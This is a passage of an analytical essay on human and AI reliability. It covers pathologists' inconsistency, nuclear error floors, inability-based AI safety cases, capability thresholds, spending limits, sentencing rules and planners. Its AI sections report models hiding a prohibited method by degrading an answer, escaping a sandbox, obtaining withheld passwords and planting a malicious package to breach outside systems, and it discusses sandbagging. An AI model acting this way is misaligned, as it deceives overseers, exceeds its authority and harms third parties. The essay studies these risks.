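| Class | Example | Same class on second reading | Agreement with expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 76.7% | 92% |
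| II | Moderately abnormal mole | 35.2% | 25% |
| III | Severely abnormal mole, or melanoma that has not invaded | 59.5% | 40% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | 63.2% | 43% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 82.6% | 72% |

The third column groups slides by the pathologist's own first diagnosis, and the fourth by the diagnosis of three experienced specialists. A change of class can mean a different operation, since the suggested treatment is to cut less than 5 mm beyond the mole for class II and at least 1 cm for class IV. Yet 86% of the pathologists in the first round called themselves moderately to extremely confident in such diagnoses.

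The study deliberately used hard cases. Class I made up a tenth of its slides, compared with 83% of biopsies in ordinary practice. Elmore and colleagues estimate that a panel would confirm about 83% of diagnoses in ordinary practice. Diagnoses are much more consistent for obvious cases at either end of the scale than for those in the middle, so an institution that relies on pathologists can at least see which diagnoses are less reliable.

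The more skilled of these pathologists were somewhat more consistent. *Pathologist Characteristics Associated with Accuracy and Reproducibility of Melanocytic Skin Lesion Interpretation* (Elder, Piepkorn and colleagues, 2018) compared those who had specialist training in skin pathology with those who didn't. The specialists repeated their own diagnosis 70% of the time, compared with 65% for the others, and matched the panel's diagnosis 60% of the time, compared with 47%. The panel members were also specialists, so shared training may account for some of the second difference.

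These figures also put a minimum on steady error. If the non-specialists were right 47% of the time, they can't have repeated a right answer more often than that. But they repeated some answer 65% of the time, so on at least 18% of slides they must have given the same wrong answer twice. For specialists the minimum is 10%. (The accuracy figures include some pathologists who did only the first round, so both numbers are approximate.)

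Years of practice are a poorer guide to accuracy than training is. Pathologists with twenty or more years of experience matched the panel 49% of the time, the same as those with fewer than five, and those in between did better.

Small studies in other fields have had mixed results. In *Classification of distal radius fractures in children*, twelve doctors sorted wrist fractures twice. The study measured each doctor's self-agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Junior registrars averaged 0.66, senior registrars 0.79 and consultants 0.74, but the most experienced consultant scored only 0.63. In *Ultrasound of the uterosacral ligaments*, experience made no significant difference among six people reading pelvic scans. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists reread 65 lung scans, and each changed their mind on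 11 to 21 of them.

*Intraobserver and Interobserver Agreement between Six Radiologists Describing mpMRI Features*, a study of prostate scans, found that inexperienced radiologists were mostly more consistent than experienced ones in describing what they saw. But they gave lower suspicion scores to the lesions that turned out to matter, an average of 4.09 out of 5 against 4.58. The experienced group may have been more suspicious of everything. Even so, a hospital would want to check how many cancers the inexperienced radiologists missed before choosing them for their consistency.

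Experts can be much more consistent when the question is simpler. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues (2026) trained pathologists to estimate the share of tumour cells that carry a protein relevant to drug treatment. When retested the next day, the pathologists put a sample on the same side of a 1% cutoff 96% of the time, and on the same side of a 50% cutoff 91% of the time. However, the company that ran the training also ran the study, and choosing between two options a day later is far easier than choosing among five after eight months. The result suggests but does not prove that a standard procedure and a narrower question improve consistency more than choosing a different expert does.

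### The floor under human error

Reading a biopsy is hard, so some inconsistency is unsurprising, but people also fail at tasks that take almost no skill. Nuclear engineers need to estimate how often such failures happen to calculate the risk of an accident, a practice called human reliability analysis. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains a method that analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use.

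For a simple act such as pressing a button or turning a dial, the analyst starts from an error probability of 0.001. At that rate, a person pressing a thousand buttons has a 37% chance of getting them all right. The analyst then considers eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the controls, fitness for duty, and how the plant organises work. Each can multiply the starting figure. If stress doubles the probability and a confusing procedure multiplies it by five, the result is 0.01. The analyst makes a separate estimate for errors in noticing a problem and deciding what to do about it, and adds the two estimates together.

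Several bad conditions together can push the product above 1, which is impossible for a probability. In that case the analyst uses

$$p = \frac{p_0 M}{p_0(M-1)+1},$$

where p₀ is the starting probability and M is the product of all the multipliers. This amounts to multiplying the odds of failure instead of the probability. With p₀ = 0.001 and M = 2,000, plain multiplication gives 2 and the formula gives 0.67.

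The eight conditions do not include intelligence, and only two of them, training and fitness for duty, describe the person. Analysts estimate how long a decision will take from the performance of an average operator, since they can't know who will be on shift.

Good conditions can lower the estimate, but Whaley and colleagues suggest never putting the chance of a single human failure below one in 100,000. They take the rate of fatal heart attacks among men in their forties as about one in a million per hour. An analyst who puts the chance of an operator's mistake at one in a million is therefore ignoring an equally likely way for the operator to fail, along with countless other unlikely ones. Extra time doesn't justify going below the limit either, because an early mistake may be impossible to undo. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators had many hours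 and still made mistakes.

The floor is more a convention than a measurement. In work for EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, Parry notes that these methods rely on models of human performance backed by relatively little data from real events, so very low estimates meet with scepticism. The NRC has since collected error data from the research literature to support newer methods. Whatever the exact figure, one in 100,000 is far above the ceiling of one in a billion per flight hour that aviation regulators set for catastrophic failures. The units differ, but no employer could close a gap that large by hiring a steadier person.

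### Why a stranger is easier to predict than an unfamiliar model

An analyst can estimate an operator's error rate without knowing who the operator will be, because operators are so alike. They all get tired and lose focus. They have the same kind of eyes and hands, and they grew up among other people, learning basic skills such as counting long before they learned to run a reactor. Hiring narrows the differences further, since people who reach a given job have usually passed similar courses and interviews. A more capable clerk and a less capable one will probably make many of the same mistakes at somewhat different rates.

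This background lets an employer infer a great deal from a little evidence. Someone who can explain a contract can almost certainly count the boxes in a photograph. The same inference fails for AI models. *Humanity's First Exam* showed that some models write excellent software and still miscount objects in pictures. There is also no population of similar models comparable to the men in the heart-attack figures, since each new model can fail in different places. Choosing a less able model therefore doesn't assure a buyer of familiar weaknesses, as choosing a less able person does for an employer.

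An employer can foresee what kind of failure to expect from people and roughly how often, but correlations of about 0.2 are too weak to identify who will fail. Even the pathologists' first readings did not reliably predict their own second readings.

Models have an advantage here, because an owner can test the same system that will do the work. Elmore and colleagues needed more than three years to collect their data, partly because only one pathologist at a time could have each set of slides. The owner of a model that reads images could test it on digital copies of all 240 slides a hundred times, and then put that model to work. A hospital can't do that with a pathologist, who would get tired and start to remember the slides.

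## Limiting harm by limiting ability

A buyer might worry about both how often a system fails and how bad a failure could be. The case for choosing a weaker system is much better for the second worry. A bookkeeper who doesn't know how to move money abroad can't steal it that way, however careless or dishonest they are.

In *When will AI surpass us at being limited?*, Grace (2026) gives four reasons why limited people are easier to deal with. They can bind themselves to a promise, their faces show what they are thinking, their characters are hard to change, and they can do only limited damage. All four are advantages only when somebody else has to trust the limited person. Grace knows of no situation in which a creature alone in the universe would be better off with less ability.

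### Tied hands

The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic argument that being unable to give way can be an advantage. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. If the buyer announces a limit of $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe it. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. An agent buying on a board's behalf is in the same position if the board has authorised only $16,000 and can't meet again for months.

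This works only if the seller can see the limit and the buyer can't undo it. Otherwise the seller might, for instance, pay the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. It also backfires if the seller has already made an equally binding promise to take no less than $19,000, because then there is no sale and both lose.

The agent in this example may be the best negotiator in the city, since the board has limited the agent's authority, not their ability. The same applies to an AI model that haggles for a shop. If the payment software rejects any price below the shop's minimum, even a brilliant model can't accept less. If the minimum appears only in the model's instructions, a weaker model is probably a worse choice, since larger models generally broke fewer rules in the airline tests. So commitment is a reason to set firm limits on a model's authority, but not much of a reason to buy a weak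 model.

### Faces and characters

People find it hard to hide their feelings, and Grace points out that we tend to fear those who can. The nearest equivalent in a model is the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Anthropic reports that an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview got the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then reasoned that its final answer shouldn't be too accurate. Anyone who read that reasoning could see the deception.

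Newer models may be harder to read. Park reports in *OpenAI's Astra System Card Confirms First Model to Reach Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* that GPT-6 Astra's internal traces are much less legible than its predecessor's. Park attributes this to the model's architecture, so greater ability need not make a model less legible. Still, a buyer who has to audit a model's reasoning has a sensible reason to prefer the predecessor.

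Grace argues that someone who has been kind for five years will probably stay kind, because people find it hard to behave entirely differently. A creature with more freedom in how it behaves could act kind for five years and then stop. But weak AI models lack this human stability too, because anyone who can rewrite a model's instructions or retrain it can change how it behaves. Models' behaviour also hasn't clearly worsened as they have become more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as the company's most aligned so far on an automated audit, meaning that its behaviour best matched what the company intended.

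The remaining reason, that limited ability limits damage, carries over best from people to models. Grace suggests that a firm might prefer a human accountant to an extremely capable AI system because it can be sure the human can't hack its accounts. AI developers have based a formal argument on this kind of inability.

### The argument from inability

In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, companies write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, drew one up for hacking. It rests on inability, the claim that a model couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. The alternatives are to argue that safeguards would stop the model, or that it could cause the harm but reliably won't. The argument goes as follows:

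1. The developer states the harm it wants to rule out, in this case an unacceptable increase in risk from cyberattacks.
2. It breaks the harm down into scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the model helps a technical person with no security training to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest scenarios, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
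3. It chooses test tasks that need the same skills. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text.
4. Experts or experiments establish how well people at different skill levels do on these tasks. This sets the score that the model must not reach. In the example, a non-expert with the model's help must not do as well as a cybersecurity apprentice.
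5. Testers try hard to get the model to succeed, using better prompts, software tools and extra training.
6. If the model still falls short, the developer concludes that it can't cause the harm in these scenarios.

Testers can't cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues therefore also want the developer to watch for new ones after release and be ready to take the model offline.

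According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is implicitly arguing that it can't do harm because it lacks the ability. If an attack requires a skill that the model lacks, the model can't supply it, but the attack may still fail for other reasons even if the model has the skill. A high score therefore removes this reason to think the model is safe without showing that it is dangerous.

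### Capability thresholds, and what is left of them

Anthropic built its 2023 release policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, around this reasoning. If a model crossed an ability threshold, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, the company would have to add stricter safeguards. A later version allowed release under the ordinary safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

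For a while, developers could easily argue that their models were safe because the models did badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* calls this "safety-through-incompetence". The argument began to fail in biology, where OpenAI treated a version of GPT-5 as highly capable in 2025 as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The following February, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could "no longer make a strong argument that risks are low". The tests didn't show that the risks were high either. Laboratory trials might help to settle the question, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

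Tests of hacking ability stopped being informative more abruptly. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had solved all 35 challenges it attempted from a public set called Cybench, succeeding in all ten tries at each. The company no longer considered the set informative, and it gave only vetted partners access to the model, so it was relying on safeguards instead of the model's inability to do harm. Testing firms wrote harder exercises, but Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning from Stanford that models are mastering tests within months that were meant to last for years. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

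A cheaper model from the same range isn't necessarily too weak to do harm. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, from the flagship Sol to the fast, inexpensive Luna. OpenAI treated all three as highly capable in both hacking and biology.

In July 2026, Anthropic could still claim that one of its models lacked some dangerous abilities. It judged that Opus 5 couldn't replace the few specialists whose skills someone would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. It based this judgment partly on another of its models, Mythos 5, still being stronger in this field. It also rated the risk of Opus 5 acting against its developers' intentions as very low, partly because Opus 5 was no more capable overall than a model that already had that rating. This kind of argument is sound only if the earlier judgment was correct.

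The thresholds have also changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models don't meet the new definition but may give attackers significant help, so they may well have met the old one.

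When tests can no longer separate more capable models from less capable ones, developers rely on opinion. Anthropic asked 16 people whether an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could probably replace an entry-level worker at the company within three months. Eleven said no and five said probably or yes. The company then followed up with the five and concluded that they had misunderstood the question or been too quick to say yes. *Smokey this is not Nam or already over the red line* objects that nobody followed up with the eleven. The objection is fair, because the people who said no could have misunderstood the question too.

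### What a failed test leaves open

A low score can mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Goemans and colleagues note that tools and extra training can dramatically improve a model's performance, and that some attackers, such as governments, may have better training data than the testers. Developers who want to release a model have a reason to pick tasks it does badly on. A model might also underperform on purpose (sandbagging), though Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024. For reasons like these, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities.

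Even honest and thorough testing has trouble with rare successes. The measure that matters for harm is pass@k, because an attacker usually needs to get in only once. Just as 300 jobs without a failure leave room for a failure rate of about 1%, 300 failed attacks leave room for a success rate of about 1%. An attacker who can make 500 independent attempts at that rate will succeed at least once with probability

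$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.99.$$

Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks and succeeded twice, while Mythos Preview could do it reliably.

The argument that a model is safe because it is weak also holds for less time if people can download the model. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers once the argument fails, but it can't withdraw downloaded copies, and people can go on adding tools and training to those for years. A buyer who relies on a downloaded model's weakness is assuming that nobody will find a way to strengthen it.

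### Permissions, spending limits and split authority

Employers prevent theft by restricting what staff can do on their own, and seldom by hiring incompetent people. Schelling's essay lists several such restrictions, none of which requires a less able employee. A bank vault with a time lock stays shut until morning, so a robber gains nothing by threatening the manager. Some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm. Yale instructors couldn't change a grade once the university had recorded it, which protected them from pressure.

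Such limits do have a cost, which can often be calculated. If the owner of Schelling's house won't take less than $17,000, an agent with a limit of $16,000 loses a purchase that would have left the buyer up to $3,000 better off. Raising the limit to $18,000 allows the purchase but lets a careless agent overpay by up to $1,000. A spending limit is a dial in the sense of the first section, because the employer can see roughly what they give up and what they protect at each setting.

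Split authority limits harm by requiring two people to fail before it happens. Suppose one clerk in a hundred would approve a fraudulent payment. If two clerks have to approve it independently, the chance that it goes through falls to one in ten thousand. If the second clerk signs whatever the first has signed, the chance stays at one in a hundred. Schelling mentions that employers assign watchmen in random pairs, which makes it harder for a criminal to bribe or threaten them.

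A firm can restrict an AI model in the same ways. It can give a purchasing agent an account with $100 in it, let it work on a copy of the customer database, or require a person to approve large orders. But a very capable model may be able to get past the restriction. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from a secured computer. It escaped, gained broad internet access, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on public websites. In other sessions, early versions obtained passwords that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's skill at hacking makes it better at working around restrictions.

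The example of Grace's accountant is most persuasive here. A locked drawer is enough to stop someone who can't pick locks, and simple restrictions can likewise reliably contain a weak model. A strong model needs better restrictions, though these exist. In outside testing, Mythos Preview couldn't find any new way out of a properly configured test computer with up-to-date software. A firm can also set the limit somewhere the model can't access, such as at the bank that holds the account.

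### Rate times severity

The first section described risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity. A careless model might break rules in 10% of its runs but lose at most $100 each time, while a careful one might break them in only 0.1% of runs but lose up to $1 million each time.

| Model | Runs with a violation | Largest loss per violation | Expected loss per run, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
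| Careless, $100 limit | 10% | $100 | $10 |
| Careful, $1,000,000 limit | 0.1% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Careful, $100 limit | 0.1% | $100 | $0.10 |

The careful model breaks rules a hundred times less often, but its expected loss could be a hundred times greater. A limit of $10,000 would make the two models' expected losses equal, and a limit of $100 would make the careful model by far the safer choice. A firm that can enforce such a limit therefore has no reason to use the careless model unless that model is cheaper.

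Before it sets a limit, the firm can easily draw the wrong conclusion from experience. Over the first thousand runs, the careless model will break the rules about a hundred times, while the careful one has a 37% chance of never breaking them. A manager who judged by this record would probably relax the controls on the careful model, which could do the most damage. The firm also needs a limit on total losses, because losses of up to a hundred dollars each can add up. At a 10% violation rate, the expected loss over ten thousand runs could be as much as $100,000.

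Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, on essentially every measure it had, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on far more dangerous climbs.

A more serious version of the same problem occurred later in 2026, when Anthropic was testing Mythos 5 in a hacking exercise. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected. The model put a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a real security company's database. It kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they weren't. A less skilled model might have been just as wrong about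 its surroundings, but it would probably have failed before it reached anyone else's computers.

It is unclear how much weaker the model would have to be. Opus 4.6 almost always failed at the Firefox attacks, but an early version of it also broke into outside systems in a separate exercise with the same kind of error. A buyer who chose it because of its Firefox results would not have been safe. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents of this kind that it found. Newer models also behave better, though not well. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two later models, but isolation would have protected outsiders from all three.

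None of these limits on harm makes the work better. A model too weak to break into a bank can still add up a firm's accounts wrongly, and its failure on a hacking test is no evidence of how often it will make such mistakes. Some simple systems, such as fallback controllers, have a bound on their errors, but that bound comes from engineers verifying them in advance.

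## Replacing judgment with rules

A spending limit caps what a clerk can lose but leaves the clerk free to make any decision below it. Most large organisations go further and write rules for what to decide. They keep the capable worker but remove some of the choices, which makes the work more predictable.

The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of rule-bound organisations. His *Bureaucracy* describes offices where rules strictly limit each official's authority and only people with set qualifications may serve. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, summarise this ideal type as a hierarchy of professional, impersonal and disciplined public servants. For Weber, impersonality makes decisions calculable, because officials who ignore friendships and grudges treat similar cases alike, and citizens can work out the decision before applying. Officials are still experts, but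 they may not use their expertise on anything the rules leave out.

### What a rule costs

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. A rule takes more effort to write because somebody has to study the roads first, but a standard takes more effort to use because every driver has to guess what counts as excessive and every court has to work it out again. Rules therefore tend to be worth the extra effort when similar decisions come up often.

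A simplified version of this comparison also counts mistakes. A rule is cheaper than a standard if the number of cases n satisfies

$$n > \frac{F}{(s+e)-(r+m)},$$

where F is the extra cost of writing the rule, s and r are the costs of deciding one case under the standard and the rule, e is the average loss per case from bad judgment, and m is the average loss per case because the rule fits some cases badly. Suppose a shop spends $20,000 writing a refund rule. A manager who judges each refund uses $6 of time and loses $1 through misjudgment, while a clerk with the rule uses $1 of time and loses $2 through misfits. The rule saves $4 a case and pays for itself after 5,000 refunds. If customers' problems become more unusual and the misfit loss rises to $6, the rule saves nothing at any volume.

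Kaplow treats crudeness, a common complaint about rules, as a separate matter, since a rule can have as many exceptions as its writers are willing to work out, such as a lower speed limit in snow. Adding exceptions makes a rule fit better but takes more work, and nobody can write an exception for a case that nobody has imagined.

### How far professionals disagree

The loss from bad judgment, e in the formula, is often larger than managers think. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in *Noise* (2021), recommend measuring part of it with a noise audit, in which an organisation gives the same cases to many of its professionals and compares their answers. It can do this without knowing the right answers. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10% on the same case. The median difference was 55%, equivalent to one underwriter setting a premium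 of $9,500 and the other $16,700.

The book also reanalyses a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges sentenced the same 16 imaginary offenders. The judges were unanimous in only three cases about whether to send the offender to prison. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and the standard deviation between judges was 3.4 years. About half of the variance arose because some judges were generally harsher than others, and the rest because judges disagreed about which cases deserved harshness.

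Kahneman and colleagues split the average squared error of a set of judgments into two parts:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2.$$

Bias is how far the average judgment is from the right one, and noise is the standard deviation around that average. A rule that everyone applies identically has no noise. Even if the judges' average sentence had been exactly right, a rule that was off by 3.4 years in every case would have done no worse than the judges on this measure. Any rule with a smaller error would have done better, so even a crude rule can beat a group of experts.

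However, the formula gives the same weight to a sentence that is two years too long as to one that is two years too short, and it doesn't account for the unfairness of erring in the same direction for everyone. The study also had judges read summaries, so it doesn't show what they would have learned from meeting the offenders.

### Federal sentencing with and without binding rules

American sentencing is a good test of rules because Congress imposed them on experienced judges and the Supreme Court later loosened them. In a 1974 study, one judge would have given a defendant three years and another would have given the same defendant twenty. Congress responded in 1984 by creating the US Sentencing Commission, whose guidelines took effect in 1987. The guidelines use a table that gives a sentencing range for each combination of 43 levels of offence severity and six categories of criminal history.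 At level 20, someone with little or no record faces 33 to 41 months. Judges had to stay within the range except in limited circumstances.

In 2005 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that binding sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and it made them advisory. Two decisions in 2007, *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, gave judges more freedom. Many courthouses assign cases to judges at random, so large differences in average sentences between judges in the same courthouse probably come from the judges themselves.

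*Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014) used this design with almost 400,000 defendants and found that disparities between judges had doubled. A 2013 working version gives the figures in months and summarises two earlier studies of the guidelines' introduction. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) covers 413 judges and 143,589 cases in 30 cities. It compares how far each judge's sentences were, on average, from the bottom of the guideline range.

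| Measure | Before the guidelines | Binding guidelines | Advisory guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected difference between two judges | 17%, or 4.9 months (1986–87) | 11%, or 3.9 months (1988–93) | |
| Share of variation in sentences due to the judge | 2.32% (1984–85) | 1.24% (1994–95) | |
| Extra prison time from a judge one standard deviation harsher than average | | 2.6 months | 5.3 months (after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*) |
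| Average spread between judges in the same city, in percentage points | | | 18.2 (2005–07), rising to 27.6 (2011–17) |

All four measures changed in the direction expected if rules reduce disparity. In the first row, the difference between judges fell by about a third when measured as a percentage but by only a fifth when measured in months, because sentences became longer.

The Commission found that the spread grew in 25 of the 30 cities and shrank in a few. It left out cases in which a legal minimum sentence overrode the guidelines, since judges had little discretion there. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* compares the typical sentences of 873 judges in 159 courthouses from 2016 to 2020. Judges' median sentences differed by more than 60 months in five courthouses and were identical in seven. Some judges had as few as 50 cases, so chance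 must account for part of these gaps.

Rules for judges also don't limit other people's discretion. Yang found that prosecutors seemed to decide whether to bring charges with a mandatory minimum partly based on who the judge was. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013) criticizes most research on disparity for taking the guideline range as given, although the range depends on charging, plea bargaining and fact-finding. Sentencing rules therefore guarantee consistency only at the sentencing step, and two defendants who did the same thing can still receive different sentences if prosecutors charge them differently.

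A rule can also make every sentence wrong in the same way. For years the sentencing guidelines treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine, a ratio Congress later cut to 18 to 1. *Kimbrough* allowed judges to depart from the 100-to-1 ratio if they disagreed with it. This increased disparity, but some of the new sentences were probably fairer than the consistent ones they replaced.

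In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of judges said that advisory guidelines best served the purposes of sentencing, and 3% preferred binding ones. They may value the freedom to fit a sentence to a person, or they may just like having the power. The system has since become looser. Since November 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025), sentencing no longer includes a step in which judges consider the guidelines' own list of grounds for departing from the range, because courts had come to rely on broader factors that Congress set out in law.

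### Simple formulas against experts

Expert judgment is easier to compare with rules on predictions, such as whether a patient will relapse or a student will graduate, than on judges' sentences, which can't be checked against a right answer. The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts with statistical formulas, and the formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. In 2000, a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%.

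The gap can be larger in hiring. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) compared overall impressions with formulas as ways of combining the same information about candidates, such as test scores and interview ratings. Impressions correlated 0.28 with later job performance, and formulas correlated 0.44. By the conversion in the section on choosing people, an employer would pick the better of two candidates 59% of the time using impressions and 65% of the time using formulas.

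Replacing judgment with rules provides the best evidence for the everyday belief that a simpler system is more dependable. A formula that adds up five personality test scores can do almost nothing else a psychologist can do, but it is more consistent and more accurate at telling psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Part of the reason is that it always gives the same answer for the same scores. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with 29 clinicians who had made these diagnoses from test results. He fitted a formula to each clinician's own judgments, and most of the formulas diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied each clinician's usual approach every time.

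A formula needs a narrow question, the same inputs for every case and, usually, a record of past outcomes. People still have to supply the inputs, some of which are themselves expert judgments. Meehl also described a case where the expert should overrule the formula. The formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken a leg.

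An employer could let experts overrule the formula only in such cases, but experts tend to find too many of them. *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, examines 15 firms that had introduced a hiring test for low-skilled service jobs. It reports that managers who overruled the test more often ended up with workers who left sooner. Some of the exceptions may have been justified, but on average they made hiring worse.

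### Checklists on paper and in use

A checklist takes away much less discretion than a formula. The surgeon still decides how to operate, but the team must confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the number of sponges. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues published a study of eight hospitals in eight countries that adopted a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. Ontario later told its hospitals to use surgical checklists, and David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 of those hospitals.

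| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, falling to 0.8% | 0.71%, falling to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, falling to 7.0% | 3.86%, falling to 3.82% |

Chance could explain both of the small changes in Ontario. The 95% confidence interval for deaths runs from a 20% fall in the odds to a 3% rise, which is compatible with a useful benefit but not with the near-halving found in the earlier study.

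Some of the difference may come from weaknesses in the 2009 study, which had no control group and used hospitals that had agreed to take part. The two studies also differ in how closely staff were watched. Haynes's team tracked six safety steps and found that staff completed all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% after it. In Ontario, hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance. A government mandate is unlikely to have achieved better compliance than a closely supervised pilot, so the Ontario figures probably count ticked boxes. A later Norwegian trial, which randomised the order in which surgical departments adopted the checklist, found that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The checklist can evidently help when a team really uses it, but an organisation that mandates it can only be sure that staff will fill in the form.

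### Cases the rule did not foresee

Following a rule properly can also cause harm. At Three Mile Island, the reactor operators had learned in training never to let a tank called the pressurizer fill completely with water. The rule was sensible for the situations its writers had in mind. But during the 1979 accident, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, which made the water level in the pressurizer rise. The operators cut back the emergency cooling to stop the tank from filling, and the core overheated.

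Unforeseen cases can be small, and staff deal with these all day by bending rules slightly. Work-to-rule action shows how much an organisation depends on this. Instead of striking, workers follow every regulation to the letter and do only what their job descriptions include. In 1968, American air traffic controllers caused long delays by keeping aircraft exactly as far apart as the manual required. James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes a dispute at Caterpillar, the construction machinery maker, in which workers went back to the procedures engineers had specified, knowing that their own methods were faster and better.

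Work-to-rule is effective because the employer has no rule to enforce against it. It also suggests that studies of rules overstate what rules do alone, since the people applying them also quietly use their judgment. A firm that has a machine apply its rules may get something close to a permanent work-to-rule.

### Planners and language models

Computers can follow some rules without any human judgment. With a classical planner, for example, someone describes a problem in a formal language, usually PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language). The description lists the objects, the starting state, the goal, and what each action requires and changes. The planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If the program is correct, the planner is sound, meaning that every plan it returns will work in the world as described. A planner is also complete if it finds a plan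 whenever one exists, given enough time and memory.

Researchers often compare planners with language models on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 and another early model solved none of the problems with five blocks. The planner Fast Downward found the shortest plans in an average of 0.149 seconds. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) repeated the comparison with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used far larger problems and, in a later revision, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

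| Blocksworld problems | Language model | Best planner tested |
|---|---|---|
| 600 with 3 to 5 blocks (2024) | o1-preview: 97.8% | Fast Downward: 100% |
| 110 with 6 to 20 blocks (2024) | o1-preview: 23.6% | Fast Downward: 100%, in a follow-up |
| 45 with up to 477 blocks (2025–26) | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 76% | Scorpion Maidu: 64% |

In 2024 the planner was better than o1-preview in every respect. It took about a quarter of a second per small problem, compared with 40 seconds for o1-preview, and cost almost nothing to run. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave o1-preview 100 problems that had no solution. It correctly identified 27 as unsolvable and produced a full plan for 54 others.

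Later results show that the planner is no longer simply more capable at planning than the language model. Across eight kinds of planning problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks, while Scorpion Maidu, a planner that had won a category of the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved 234. The planner still won easily on some kinds, such as scheduling a lift, where it solved all 45 problems and Gemini solved 36. Each planner had half an hour and 8 gigabytes of memory per task, and the language model used vastly more computing power.

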